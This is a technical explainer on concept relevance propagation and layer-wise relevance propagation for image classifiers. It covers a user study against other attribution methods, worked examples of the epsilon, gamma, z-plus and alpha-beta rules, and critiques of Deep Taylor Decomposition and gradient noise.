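The researchers fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks. For one, they added the border to the training images of 30 randomly chosen classes, so the border became a clue to those classes. For the other, they added it to every training image, so it was useless as a clue. All the test images had the border. In the images shown for the first network, cropping the border away lowered the class score by at least 20%, and by 31.2% on average. For the second network, the score changed by less than 2%.

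Each of the study's 125 participants saw only one of five methods, with 25 people per method. After some instructions, they judged 14 explanations, seven from each network, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanations from 0 to 9.

CRP competed with four methods that each produce a single map:

- LRP, in the ordinary form without conditions.
- Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over a series of images between a blank baseline and the real one.
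- SHAP, which hides different combinations of image regions and measures how the output changes.
- Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the channels of a late convolutional layer and produces a coarse map.

In the results below, the true positive rate is the share of correct answers when the border mattered, and the true negative rate is the share when it did not. Guessing would give about 50% for both.

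| Method | True positive rate | True negative rate | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax | 89.1% | 72.6% | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | about 69% | about 48% | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | about 70% | about 44% | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

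The approximate rates for SHAP and LRP follow from their published accuracy A and F1 score F, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Because each participant saw equally many images from both networks, the true positive rate equals F·(1 − A)/(1 − F). The same formula reproduces the published rates of the other three methods to within half a percentage point.

CRP was significantly more accurate than every other method, with p-values below 0.0008. The comparison with LRP is the most informative, since CRP splits up the same kind of map. People who saw LRP maps said that the border mattered in about 70% of the cases where it did, but also in about 56% of the cases where it did not. With CRP, the figures were 89% and 27%. The LRP maps sometimes showed a lot of relevance on the border even for the network that had not learned to use it, so a single map did little to help people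 tell the two networks apart.

Participants' impressions did not match their results. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at 77%, although they did barely better than chance. CRP received the lowest clarity rating, but the difference between it and Grad-CAM was well within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that the amount of information overwhelmed some people. An explanation can evidently feel clear without being useful, which is a reason to distrust ratings of how much users like a map.

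### What the study leaves open

For each of the four most relevant channels in one layer, the CRP group saw a conditional map, a masked copy of the input, masked example images and a suggested text label. MILAN, a program that describes a channel's example images in words, drafted the labels, and the researchers edited them where they thought it necessary. A label that mentioned a frame or border could have given participants much of the answer.

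No group saw ordinary maps with labels, or conditional maps with examples chosen by activation. The study therefore supports the combination of CRP, RelMax and labels, but does not show how much each part contributed. It also did not vary the propagation rule. The methods tested included Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, which both use gradients, but not plain gradient maps, so the results do not directly compare CRP with gradient saliency.

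The participants were lay people, some of whom may have spent hours on unrelated tasks before this one. Experts might gain more from CRP, or might already read an ordinary map better than lay people do. The researchers chose 25 people per method so that the differences in accuracy would reach statistical significance. If they based that number on the study's own results, the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence.

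The study is also limited by its task, because participants knew which artifact to look for and the researchers had selected images where the border had either a large effect or almost none. The study shows that CRP helps people check a specific suspicion. Finding an unknown flaw is harder, and the evidence that CRP helps with this consists of cases such as the watermark, where the people searching had designed the method.

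CRP can also help correct a reader's first impression. In a network that classified faces as male or female, the ordinary map for a woman in a yellow top had negative relevance around her collar. The examples for the channels involved showed shirt collars, often with ties, which suggested that the network treated this type of clothing as evidence against "female". A reader who saw only the map might have attributed the negative relevance to the colour of her top.

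The number of channels is also a burden. In the layer used for the study, which has 512 channels, it took 58 channels on average to account for 85% of the relevance in favour of a prediction and 100 to account for 95%. But switching off the 14 most relevant channels lowered the network's output by 85%, and switching off 20 lowered it by 95%. A user can probably ignore most of the layer, but looking at only four channels will often miss part of what mattered.

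### When one channel is not one concept

All these explanations treat a channel as a single concept. Achtibat and colleagues describe this as a simplification. It fails when one channel responds to several concepts or when several channels share one concept.

Some variety within a channel is harmless. A channel for apples may respond to red apples, green apples and slices, which are all forms of one concept. The channel that responded to both limousines and alligators is harder to describe with one word, and researchers call such channels polysemantic. Work cited by Achtibat and colleagues suggests that they are rare in networks trained on ImageNet, but an explanation can still mislead when one of them ranks highly, for example if a channel labelled "reptile scales" is used to explain an image of a limousine.

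Choosing the examples by class reduces this problem, because the alligator examples show what the channel does for alligators. This choice does not help when both concepts occur in the same image and support the same class. The channel then has a single relevance value for both concepts, and a mask can only keep or drop all of it.

When a concept is spread over several channels, the ranking can understate its importance. Suppose three channels for a dog's legs have 2 units of relevance each and one grass channel has 3. Grass ranks first, although the leg channels have 6 units in total. The researchers found a real group of four leg channels in a VGG-16, which differed in whether they responded to light or dark fur and to long or short fur. CRP can treat such a group as one concept by selecting its channels together and adding up their relevance. But the user must first decide which channels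 belong together, and the button channels show that similar activations are not enough to decide this.

Some channels cannot be named. For a photograph of a koala, several of the most relevant channels were located on the animal's face, but it was unclear from their examples what they had detected there. The researchers report that concepts tend to be more distinct in VGG networks than in ResNets, and in more accurate networks than in less accurate ones.

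The convention has nevertheless persisted. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies CRP to a convolutional network that takes DNA sequences as input and has an output for each cell type. It treats every filter as one concept, sums each filter's relevance over all positions, and uses conditional maps to show which bases contributed through that filter. The arithmetic doesn't require images, but a person still has to recognise what a set of DNA examples has in common.

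### Directions instead of channels

A more general remedy is to look for concepts in combinations of channels. A layer's activations at one position form a list of numbers, one per channel, and a concept can correspond to a pattern across that list, called a direction. Relevance can be divided among directions instead of channels because neurons in the next layer compute weighted sums, which can be regrouped without changing the result.

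Suppose fur raises two channels equally, so its direction is (1, 1), while stripes raise the first channel and lower the second by the same amount, so their direction is (1, −1). In one image the channels have activations of 3 and 1, which is 2 units of fur plus 1 unit of stripes. A neuron above them computes 2 times the first channel minus the second, which gives 5.

| Division | First part | Second part | Total |
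|---|---|---|---|
| By channel | Channel 1: 6 | Channel 2: −1 | 5 |
| By direction | Fur: 2 | Stripes: 3 | 5 |

Splitting the relevance by channel suggests that something in the image lowered the neuron's activation, but fur and stripes both raised it. Both splits add up to the correct total, so conservation cannot show which is better. That depends on whether the directions match patterns the network uses.

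One way to find directions is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large collection. The combination usually differs from the original activations by some error, so relevance divides between the directions and the error. If the error receives a large share, the named concepts leave much of the prediction unexplained.

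*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision* (2025) learns two directions for each concept. The decoding direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and the encoding direction describes the pattern it adds to the activations. In the fur example, the decoding direction is (½, ½), because averaging the two channels gives the 2 units of fur, and the encoding direction is (1, 1). The two directions correspond to the two halves of a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder learns its encoding directions by reconstructing the activations. This method instead fits them with a probabilistic model and accounts for how the network uses each direction. Its explanations show where it detected a concept and how much that concept contributed to the class score, much as CRP does for a channel.

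A learned direction still has no name, so a user has to look at examples to interpret it. RelMax can rank images by a direction's relevance, just as it does for a channel.

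## How do the epsilon, gamma and z-plus rules divide relevance?

The conditional maps, channel rankings and RelMax examples in CRP all depend on how each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs. Under the basic rule, input i of neuron j receives the share z_ij/z_j, its contribution divided by the neuron's weighted sum. The epsilon, gamma and z-plus rules each replace this fraction with a different one. CRP's masks stay the same, so switching rules changes only one factor in the CRP formula, but it can change every relevance value in the layers below.

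A single neuron is enough to compare the rules. Suppose it has three inputs with activations 2, 1 and 4, weights 3, 3 and −2, and no bias. The inputs contribute 6, 3 and −8, so the weighted sum is 1. The neuron has a relevance of 1 to pass down to its inputs.

| Rule | Input 1 (+6) | Input 2 (+3) | Input 3 (−8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 3 | −8 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −4 | 0.5 |
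| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 2.31 | 1.15 | −2.46 | 1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Z-plus | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

Because the contributions nearly cancel, the basic rule turns 1 unit of relevance into 9 positive and 8 negative units. The other rules produce smaller numbers. Input 1 gets twice as much relevance as input 2 in every row, so the rules differ only in the overall size of the relevances and in how they treat input 3.

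### The epsilon rule

The epsilon rule adds a small positive constant ε to the size of the denominator:

R_(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j.

The epsilon term keeps the denominator away from zero. In the example, it raises the denominator from 1 to 2, which halves every message. The signs and relative sizes of the messages stay the same, so input 3 still has the largest absolute relevance.

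The epsilon rule does not conserve relevance. A neuron without a bias passes down the fraction |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε) and absorbs the rest. With ε = 1, a neuron with a sum of 1 absorbs half of its relevance, while one with a sum of 100 absorbs about 1%. The rule therefore reduces the relevance passed down by neurons whose inputs were weak or nearly cancelled, and hardly affects those with a large sum. Raising ε dims the map and also changes how much neurons count relative to one another. The rule becomes the basic rule as ε approaches zero, and the relevance passed down approaches zero as ε grows without limit.

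The same ε can have very different effects in different layers. If all the contributions in the example were ten times larger, the sum would be 10 and the neuron would absorb only 1/11 of its relevance, or about 9%.

Some papers, such as Nyiri and Gibaru's *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), leave out the sign term and just add ε to the sum. This makes no difference for an active ReLU neuron, whose sum is positive. But if a neuron's sum is −1 and ε is 1, the denominator becomes zero, which the rule is meant to prevent. A negative sum can occur at the output, where class scores have no ReLU. Achtibat and colleagues include the sign term and set sign(0) to 1, so the denominator is never zero.

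### The gamma rule

The gamma rule gives positive weights extra influence before dividing relevance. Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, give the usual formula, which in the notation used here is

R_(i←j) = x_i · (w_ij + γ · w_ij⁺) / Σ_k x_k · (w_kj + γ · w_kj⁺) · R_j,

where w⁺ means max(0, w) and γ is a positive number. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so a positive weight always gives a positive contribution (or zero). The rule therefore multiplies each positive contribution by 1 + γ and leaves the negative ones unchanged. With γ = 0.25, the contributions in the example become 7.5, 3.75 and −8, which sum to 3.25. Dividing by 3.25 gives the values in the table.

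The shares add up to 1, so the gamma rule conserves relevance in a network without biases. Carbone and colleagues treat a bias as an extra input with an activation of 1, so the bias receives a share of the relevance and the other inputs receive the rest.

The rule reduces the influence of negative contributions by making them smaller relative to the positive ones and by increasing the denominator, which shrinks all the messages. With γ = 0.25, input 3 still has the largest absolute relevance, but with γ = 1, input 1 does. The two are equal when 6 · (1 + γ) = 8, or γ = 1/3. If the inputs belonged to three different channels, a ranking of the channels by absolute relevance would change at that value, even though the network had not changed.

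The gamma rule also limits how much a neuron can amplify relevance. Let P be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and N the total size of its negative ones, here 9 and 8. The positive messages add up to

(1 + γ) · P / ((1 + γ) · P − N)

times the incoming relevance, and the negative messages to −N / ((1 + γ) · P − N) times it. An active ReLU neuron without a bias has P greater than N, so the denominator is always greater than γ · P. The positive total is therefore less than (1 + γ)/γ times the incoming relevance, and the negative total is less than 1/γ times it in size. These limits are 5 and 4 for γ = 0.25, and 2 and 1 for γ = 1. The basic rule has no such limit. Unlike the effect of ε, these limits do not depend on the scale of the activations.

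### Z-plus and the alpha-beta rule

Setting γ to zero gives the basic rule. As γ increases, the boosted positive contributions outweigh everything else, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by γ shows what remains in the limit:

R_(i←j) = z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ · R_j,

where z_ij⁺ is max(0, z_ij). This is the z-plus rule. The gamma rule gets there gradually: at γ = 10, input 3 still has a relevance of about −0.09.

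Z-plus shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so a neuron cannot amplify relevance. The denominator leaves out the bias, so z-plus conserves relevance even in networks with biases. The only exception is a neuron that is active purely because of its bias. None of its inputs contributes positively, so none can receive the relevance, and the formula would divide by zero.

The drawback of z-plus is that it leaves negative contributions out of the explanation. Input 3 gets zero relevance, as if it were switched off, although it lowered the neuron's sum from 9 to 1. If its contribution had been −2, the sum would have been 7, and z-plus would still have divided the neuron's relevance into two thirds and one third.

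As with masked channels, an input's relevance can differ from the effect of removing it. Setting either of the first two inputs to zero would switch the neuron off and lower its activation by 1, while setting input 3 to zero would raise it by 8. The basic rule matches the effect for input 3 but overstates it for the other two, while z-plus understates it for all three.

Bach and colleagues' alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately:

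R_(i←j) = (α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1,

where z_ij⁻ is min(0, z_ij). The positive inputs together receive α times the neuron's relevance, and the negative inputs receive −β times it. With α = 2 and β = 1, the example gives 1.33, 0.67 and −1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the second term vanishes and the rule becomes z-plus, so papers also call z-plus the alpha-1-beta-0 rule.

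The notation varies between papers. Some specify only β, since α = 1 + β, and write z-plus as β = 0. Nyiri and Gibaru put a plus sign between the two terms and require α + β = 1, so the setting α = 2, β = 1 becomes α = 2, β = −1. Copying a value of β from one paper into a program that uses the other convention reverses the sign of the negative part.

The alpha-beta rule fixes the negative share of relevance in advance for all neurons, whereas the gamma rule lets it depend on each neuron's contributions. Take a neuron with contributions of 100 and −1 and a relevance of 1. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 assigns them 2 and −1, so the negative contribution gets half as much relevance in magnitude as the positive one, despite being a hundredth of its size. The gamma rule with γ = 1 assigns about 1.005 and −0.005.

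For any single neuron without a bias, however, the gamma rule is the same as an alpha-beta rule with

β = N / ((1 + γ) · P − N).

In the example, β is 8 for the basic rule, 2.46 for γ = 0.25, 0.8 for γ = 1 and 0 for z-plus. These rules therefore form a single family whose members differ in how much negative relevance a neuron can pass down. The epsilon rule instead reduces negative relevance by absorbing the same fraction of the positive and negative messages.

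Carbone and colleagues write that the alpha-beta rule conserves relevance for any α and β with α − β = 1. Conservation also requires a neuron to have both positive and negative contributions. If all its contributions are positive, no input can receive the −β part. A program that treats the missing term as zero would pass down α times the incoming relevance, doubling it when α = 2.

### How negative relevance survives z-plus

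Z-plus removes negative contributions but still passes on negative relevance from a higher layer, because it multiplies the incoming relevance by shares that are never negative. If the example neuron had a relevance of −1, its inputs would receive −0.67, −0.33 and 0.

Input 3 helped the class in this case by reducing the activation of a neuron that counted against the class. The basic rule would give input 3 a relevance of +8 and the gamma rule with γ = 1 would give it +0.8, but z-plus gives it zero. Z-plus can therefore omit evidence for a class as well as evidence against it.

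The small network with neurons A and B from the first section shows the effect of using z-plus in one or both layers. Its score is A − B = 2, and the inputs are 2, 1 and 0.

| Rule at the output | Rule below A and B | Relevance of A and B | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Basic | 4, −2 | (−2, 4, 0) |
| Basic | Z-plus | 4, −2 | (0, 2, 0) |
| Z-plus | Z-plus | 2, 0 | (1, 1, 0) |

In the second row, the first input receives relevance of 2 through A and −2 through B, which sum to zero. CRP would show both parts by computing separate conditional maps for A and B. In the third row, z-plus at the output gives B no relevance, so B's conditional map would be empty.

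In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) write that z-plus always returns positive relevances. This is true only if the incoming relevance is never negative, as when every layer uses z-plus and the class score is positive. Achtibat and colleagues use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers at the top of the network and z-plus in most of the convolutional layers below. Their convolutional layers can therefore have channels with negative relevance, such as the keyboard channel that counted against "remote control".

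### When the epsilon rule equals gradient times input

In a ReLU network, the epsilon rule gives the same map as gradient times input when ε approaches zero. The proof works backwards through the layers and shows that every neuron's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the class score f with respect to that activation:

R_j = x_j · ∂f/∂x_j.

1. At the output, the relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1, so the statement is true.
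2. Suppose it is true for every neuron j in one layer. An active ReLU neuron has x_j = z_j, so its message to input i is (x_i · w_ij / z_j) · z_j · ∂f/∂x_j, which simplifies to x_i · w_ij · ∂f/∂x_j.
3. An inactive neuron has x_j = 0, so it has no relevance and sends no message. Its ReLU also has a derivative of zero, so it adds nothing to the gradient.
4. Adding up the messages from all active neurons gives R_i = x_i · Σ_j w_ij · ∂f/∂x_j. By the chain rule, the sum is ∂f/∂x_i, so the statement is also true for the layer below.

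Repeating the last three steps down to the pixels gives gradient times input. Sixt and Landgraf credit a 2016 paper by Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues with first noting this equivalence.

Sarpong and Commey state that the two maps match for ReLU networks without biases. The proof also holds with biases as long as z_j includes the bias, because a bias then affects both maps in the same way. If a program leaves the bias out of the denominator, z_j no longer equals the activation and the two maps can differ.

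The epsilon rule and gradient times input also differ when ε is not close to zero. Each neuron on a path from the output to a pixel then multiplies the relevance by |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε). A path through ten neurons whose sums all equal ε keeps only 1/1024 of its value in gradient times input. Paths through strongly active neurons lose much less, so the two maps can rank the pixels differently. This explains why Achtibat and colleagues describe the methods as highly similar but not identical.

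The equivalence doesn't hold for other activation functions, even when ε is tiny. LRP multiplies by the ratio of a neuron's activation to its sum, while the gradient multiplies by the slope of the activation function. For an active ReLU neuron, both are 1. For a tanh neuron, whose activation levels off near 1, a sum of 2 gives a ratio of about 0.48 and a slope of about 0.07. The epsilon rule therefore passes relevance down through neurons where the gradient has almost vanished.

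The gamma and z-plus rules generally differ from gradient times input in ReLU networks too, because they change the balance between positive and negative contributions. If a neuron has only positive contributions and no bias, the basic, gamma and z-plus rules all divide its relevance the same way.

### Networks with negative activations

The usual gamma formula boosts positive weights, which is the same as boosting positive contributions only if the activations are not negative. Many networks have negative activations, such as those that use tanh or a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of setting them to zero. The first layer of an ordinary ReLU network can also receive negative inputs. For example, Achtibat and colleagues subtract average colour values from each image before passing it to the network, which makes some pixel values negative.

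Suppose input 3 in the example had an activation of −4 and a weight of 2. Its contribution would still be −8, but all three weights would now be positive. The usual formula would multiply every contribution by 1 + γ. This factor cancels out, so the rule would have no effect and the result would be 6, 3 and −8 for any γ.

The gamma rule can also produce enormous relevances, even though it is meant to keep them small. If the contributions of 6 and 3 came from negative activations with negative weights, the formula would boost only the −8. The denominator would then be 9 − 8 · (1 + γ) = 1 − 8γ, which is zero at γ = 1/8.

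The solution is to apply the boost to contributions instead of weights. Negative sums also need a case of their own, because boosting the positive contributions of a neuron with a negative sum can push the denominator towards zero. The generalised gamma rule therefore boosts the contributions that have the same sign as the sum:

- If z_j > 0, the share is (z_ij + γ · z_ij⁺) / (z_j + γ · Σ_k z_kj⁺).
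- If z_j < 0, the share is (z_ij + γ · z_ij⁻) / (z_j + γ · Σ_k z_kj⁻).

A bias counts as one more contribution in these sums. With γ = 1, both versions of the example neuron now give shares of 1.2, 0.6 and −0.8, whatever the signs of the activations and weights. A neuron with contributions of −6, −3 and 8 gives the same shares, because its sum is negative and the formula therefore boosts the two negative contributions. When activations are non-negative and sums are positive, the generalised rule is identical to the usual one.

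Published results do not always make clear which version of the gamma rule a program used. For example, Carbone and colleagues give the usual formula and apply the rule with γ = 0.1 to networks with leaky ReLUs. Taken literally, their formula would also boost some negative contributions, although these are probably small because a leaky ReLU shrinks negative values.

The z-plus rule has the same two versions. One takes the positive part of the weight, and the other, which Achtibat and colleagues use, takes the positive part of the whole contribution. Only the second works as intended when activations can be negative.

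### The Deep Taylor argument for the rules

So far, the only reason to prefer one rule over another has been the size and sign of the relevances it produces. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) wrote that the choice of LRP rules had been mainly heuristic, and they tried to derive the rules from a more general principle.

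Their starting point is to compare an image x with a similar image x̃ for which the class score is zero, called a root point. For a network that detects buildings, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged. A first-order Taylor expansion at the root point gives

f(x) ≈ Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivatives taken at x̃.

Each term in the Taylor expansion is the relevance of one pixel. A pixel that is the same in the input image and the root point has no relevance. Finding a nearby root point for a deep network requires a slow search that may fail. Deep Taylor Decomposition instead applies the expansion to one neuron at a time, where root points are easy to find.

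Take a ReLU neuron whose relevance equals its activation. Its root points are the input activations that make the weighted sum exactly zero. One way to find such a point is to start from the actual activations x and move in a straight line, in some direction v, until the sum reaches zero. The required step is t = z_j / Σ_k w_kj · v_k, and the root point is x̃ = x − t · v. Since the neuron's derivative with respect to input i is w_ij, the Taylor terms become

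R_(i←j) = w_ij · v_i / (Σ_k w_kj · v_k) · R_j.

Each choice of the direction v gives a propagation rule. Setting v equal to x, which means moving straight towards the origin, gives the basic rule. Multiplying the components of x that have positive weights by 1 + γ gives the gamma rule, and keeping only those components gives z-plus. For the example neuron, with activations of 2, 1 and 4, the root points are as follows.

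| Rule | Direction | Root point | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (2, 1, 4) | (0, 0, 0) | 6, 3, −8 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (4, 2, 4) | (1.6, 0.8, 3.6) | 1.2, 0.6, −0.8 |
| Z-plus | (2, 1, 0) | (1.78, 0.89, 4) | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| W-squared | (3, 3, −2) | (1.86, 0.86, 4.09) | 0.41, 0.41, 0.18 |

The rule in the last row, also from the same paper, uses the nearest root point and divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

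The root points explain why the rules disagree about input 3. The basic rule compares the neuron's actual inputs with a state where all inputs are zero. Z-plus compares them with a state where the two supporting inputs are one ninth weaker and input 3 is unchanged, so input 3 cannot receive any relevance. The w-squared rule even gives input 3 positive relevance, because in the nearest state where the neuron is off, input 3 is 4.09 instead of 4, so its lower actual value counts as support.

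The epsilon rule corresponds to the same movement toward the origin, but stopped early. With ε = 1, the movement stops halfway, at (1, 0.5, 2), where the neuron still has an activation of 0.5, which is the amount of relevance the rule absorbs.

Montavon and colleagues prefer root points that the network could produce. After a ReLU, activations can't be negative, but the nearest root point may contain negative ones. The z-plus direction avoids them by only reducing inputs with positive weights towards zero. Once those inputs are all zero, only negative contributions remain, so the sum must have reached zero along the way. This requires a zero or negative bias, which Montavon and colleagues assume. Carbone and colleagues note that the derivation covers the alpha-beta rule only at α = 1 and β = 0, where it is the same as z-plus.

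Z-plus also meets the researchers' two formal requirements. It conserves relevance and, when the incoming relevance is positive, never produces negative values. They call a map with both properties consistent. However, they point out that spreading the score evenly over all pixels or giving all of it to the first pixel would also be consistent.

One test of Deep Taylor Decomposition used a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons. Each image contained two handwritten digits, and the network had to output 100 if one of them was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. Searching for a root point of the whole network lost a large part of the relevance. Deep Taylor Decomposition conserved the relevance and gave no pixel a negative value, both with the w-squared rule and with a variant of z-plus for pixels with a minimum and maximum value. The network satisfied all the assumptions of the theory,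 including the restriction on biases, so the result confirms the algebra for this simple case.

In deeper networks, a hidden neuron's relevance depends on everything above it, so it does not usually equal the neuron's activation. Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore makes the further assumption that the relevance is the activation times a positive constant, R_j = c_j · x_j. The constant cancels out of the formula, so the same rules apply in every layer.

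### Why the derivation does not settle the choice

Sixt and Landgraf argue that this step from one neuron to a deep network fails. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, within which the gradient is constant. The first-order expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input or on that region's edge. In another region the gradient can be completely different, and the error can be arbitrarily large. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region. The factor c_j has the same problem, because it can stay constant only within one region.

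The propagation rules don't ensure that the root points stay inside that region. Sixt and Landgraf checked this on a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and no positive biases, using 1,000 random inputs. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the original input. Two points in the same region must have equal gradients, but equal gradients don't prove that they share a region, so the percentage of root points inside the region could be lower. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output at the root point was the same as at the original input, although a root point should remove what the network detected.

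The network was small and untrained, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in a real image classifier. They do show that the rules can violate the theory's assumptions even when the biases satisfy them. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

Choosing better root points leads to a different difficulty. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the layer-by-layer procedure gives

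R_i = (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i,

apart from any relevance left at the root point itself. With a root point of zero, this is gradient times input, the kind of explanation that Deep Taylor Decomposition was meant to improve on. If the root points move with the input, as they do for z-plus, the formula also includes the rate at which they move. The theory places no limit on that rate, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of root points could justify any explanation. This is a criticism of the theory's ability to select a rule. Once someone has chosen z-plus, the resulting map is fixed.

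Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function would remove the boundaries between regions, but each layer would then add higher-order derivatives, up to the number of layers in the network. The theory also has no set of axioms for z-plus or the gamma rule comparable to the four that uniquely determine Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

Achtibat and colleagues describe LRP as mathematically founded in Deep Taylor Decomposition. This is fair for a single neuron, because each root point in the table makes the sum zero and its Taylor terms are exactly the relevances of the corresponding rule. For a whole network, the derivation doesn't guarantee that the map is correct or that one rule is better than another. Sixt and Landgraf found no principled way to choose the root points, and they quote an overview of LRP that advises asking the user which kind of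 explanation is easiest to understand.

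## Which rules give less noisy and more stable maps?

Since the theory does not single out a rule, the choice must be based on how the maps behave. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), which presents an LRP method for many kinds of networks, describes ε as only a small stabiliser against division by zero and the gamma rule as a way to remove noise. Noise is one of three separate problems. Maps can also lack robustness, and a neuron whose contributions nearly cancel can pass down very large relevances of opposite sign.

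A rule can reduce one of these problems without solving the others. For example, a map may be smooth but still shift as a whole from one version of an image to the next, or it may be grainy but hardly change.

### Gradient shattering

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the gradient of an untrained ReLU network varies with the input. Their simplest networks had one input, one output and 200 neurons in each hidden layer. They set the weights at random and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradient at one input gave almost no information about the gradient at the next.

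This happens because a gradient is a sum over paths through the network. A path counts only if every neuron on it is active, and its value is the product of the weights along it. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half of the neurons in a layer and that any two inputs have a quarter of the layer's neurons active in common. Moving from one input to another then keeps half of the active neurons in each layer, but only 1/2^L of the active paths through L layers. Because the weights are random, the new paths are unrelated to the old ones, so the correlation between the two gradients is also 1/2^L. For ten layers, that is about 0.001.

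Connections that skip layers slow this decline, because many paths then pass through few neurons. In a simplified ResNet, the correlation falls as (3/4)^L, or only as 1/√L if the network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's sums to a standard mean and spread. Shattering should therefore affect gradient maps less in a ResNet than in an equally deep VGG network.

The analysis covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. It also compares gradients at different inputs, so it is more directly relevant to a map's stability than to graininess within a single map. Still, neighbouring pixels that look alike can have sharply different derivatives, because each derivative is a sum over many paths of mixed sign. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) name shattering as a frequent cause of noisy gradient-based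 maps.

In ReLU networks, the epsilon rule with a tiny ε gives the same map as gradient times input, so noise in the gradient carries over to the map. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so multiplying the gradient by them doesn't smooth out its jumps from one pixel to the next.

Z-plus relevances are also sums over paths, but with a positive starting relevance no path can have a negative value. Suppose a pixel's relevance is a sum over 10,000 independent paths. If each path contributes +1 or −1 at random, the sum is typically about 100 in size, with either sign, and redrawing all the values gives an unrelated number. If each path contributes 0 or 2 at random, the sum is close to 10,000, and redrawing all the values changes it by only about 1%. Real paths are not independent, but positive terms average out in the same way. The gamma rule falls between these two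 cases because it shrinks the negative paths without removing them.

### A small change to one neuron

The neuron from the previous section, with contributions of 6, 3 and −8, shows how the rules respond to a small change in one input. If the third input rises from 4 to 4.25, its contribution becomes −8.5 and the neuron's sum falls from 1 to 0.5. The neuron's own relevance is fixed at 1 throughout the table.

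| Rule | Messages at −8 | Messages at −8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6, 3, −8 | 12, 6, −17 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 3, 1.5, −4 | 4, 2, −5.67 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 2.31, 1.15, −2.46 | 2.73, 1.36, −3.09 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.2, 0.6, −0.8 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.89 |
| Z-plus | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |

Changing one input by about 6% doubles the messages under the basic rule, raises the positive ones by about 5% under the gamma rule with γ = 1, and has no effect under z-plus. But z-plus responds to changes in the supporting inputs. If the first contribution rose from 6 to 6.5 instead, the z-plus messages would become 0.68 and 0.32.

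The table makes the basic rule look worse than it is, because a neuron's relevance does not normally stay fixed while its activation halves. If every layer uses the basic rule, the relevance of neuron j is x_j · ∂f/∂x_j. If the derivative is 1 before and after the change, the neuron's relevance falls from 1 to 0.5 along with its activation, and the messages become 6, 3 and −8.5 instead of 12, 6 and −17. The small denominator cancels, as in the proof that the rule equals gradient times input, so a sum close to zero cannot make the messages grow without bound, and the remaining noise comes from the gradient.

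That noise appears when the neuron switches off. At a third contribution of −8.99, the neuron's activation is 0.01 and its messages are 6, 3 and −8.99. At −9, the activation and all three messages are zero. The neuron's output has changed by only 0.01, but the relevance of each input has jumped. Gradients shatter in a deep network because crossing many such switching points replaces most of the active paths.

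The gamma and z-plus rules remove this jump. When the activation and relevance are both 0.01, z-plus passes down about 0.007 and 0.003, and the gamma rule with γ = 1 passes down about 0.013, 0.007 and −0.010. These messages shrink to zero with the activation.

Relevance values can still blow up if the starting relevance does not depend on the class score. Some programs, for example, start the backward pass with a relevance of 1 for every image. Under the basic rule, the map then equals gradient times input divided by the class score, so a score near zero inflates the values across the whole map. This division scales every pixel by the same factor, so it does not make the map grainier.

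### What a larger epsilon removes

A larger ε also smooths the jump. When the neuron above has an activation of 0.01, setting ε to 1 reduces its messages from 6, 3 and −8.99 to about 0.06, 0.03 and −0.09. They too approach zero as the neuron's activation does. But strongly active neurons still pass down nearly all of their relevance, including any noise that arrived from higher layers.

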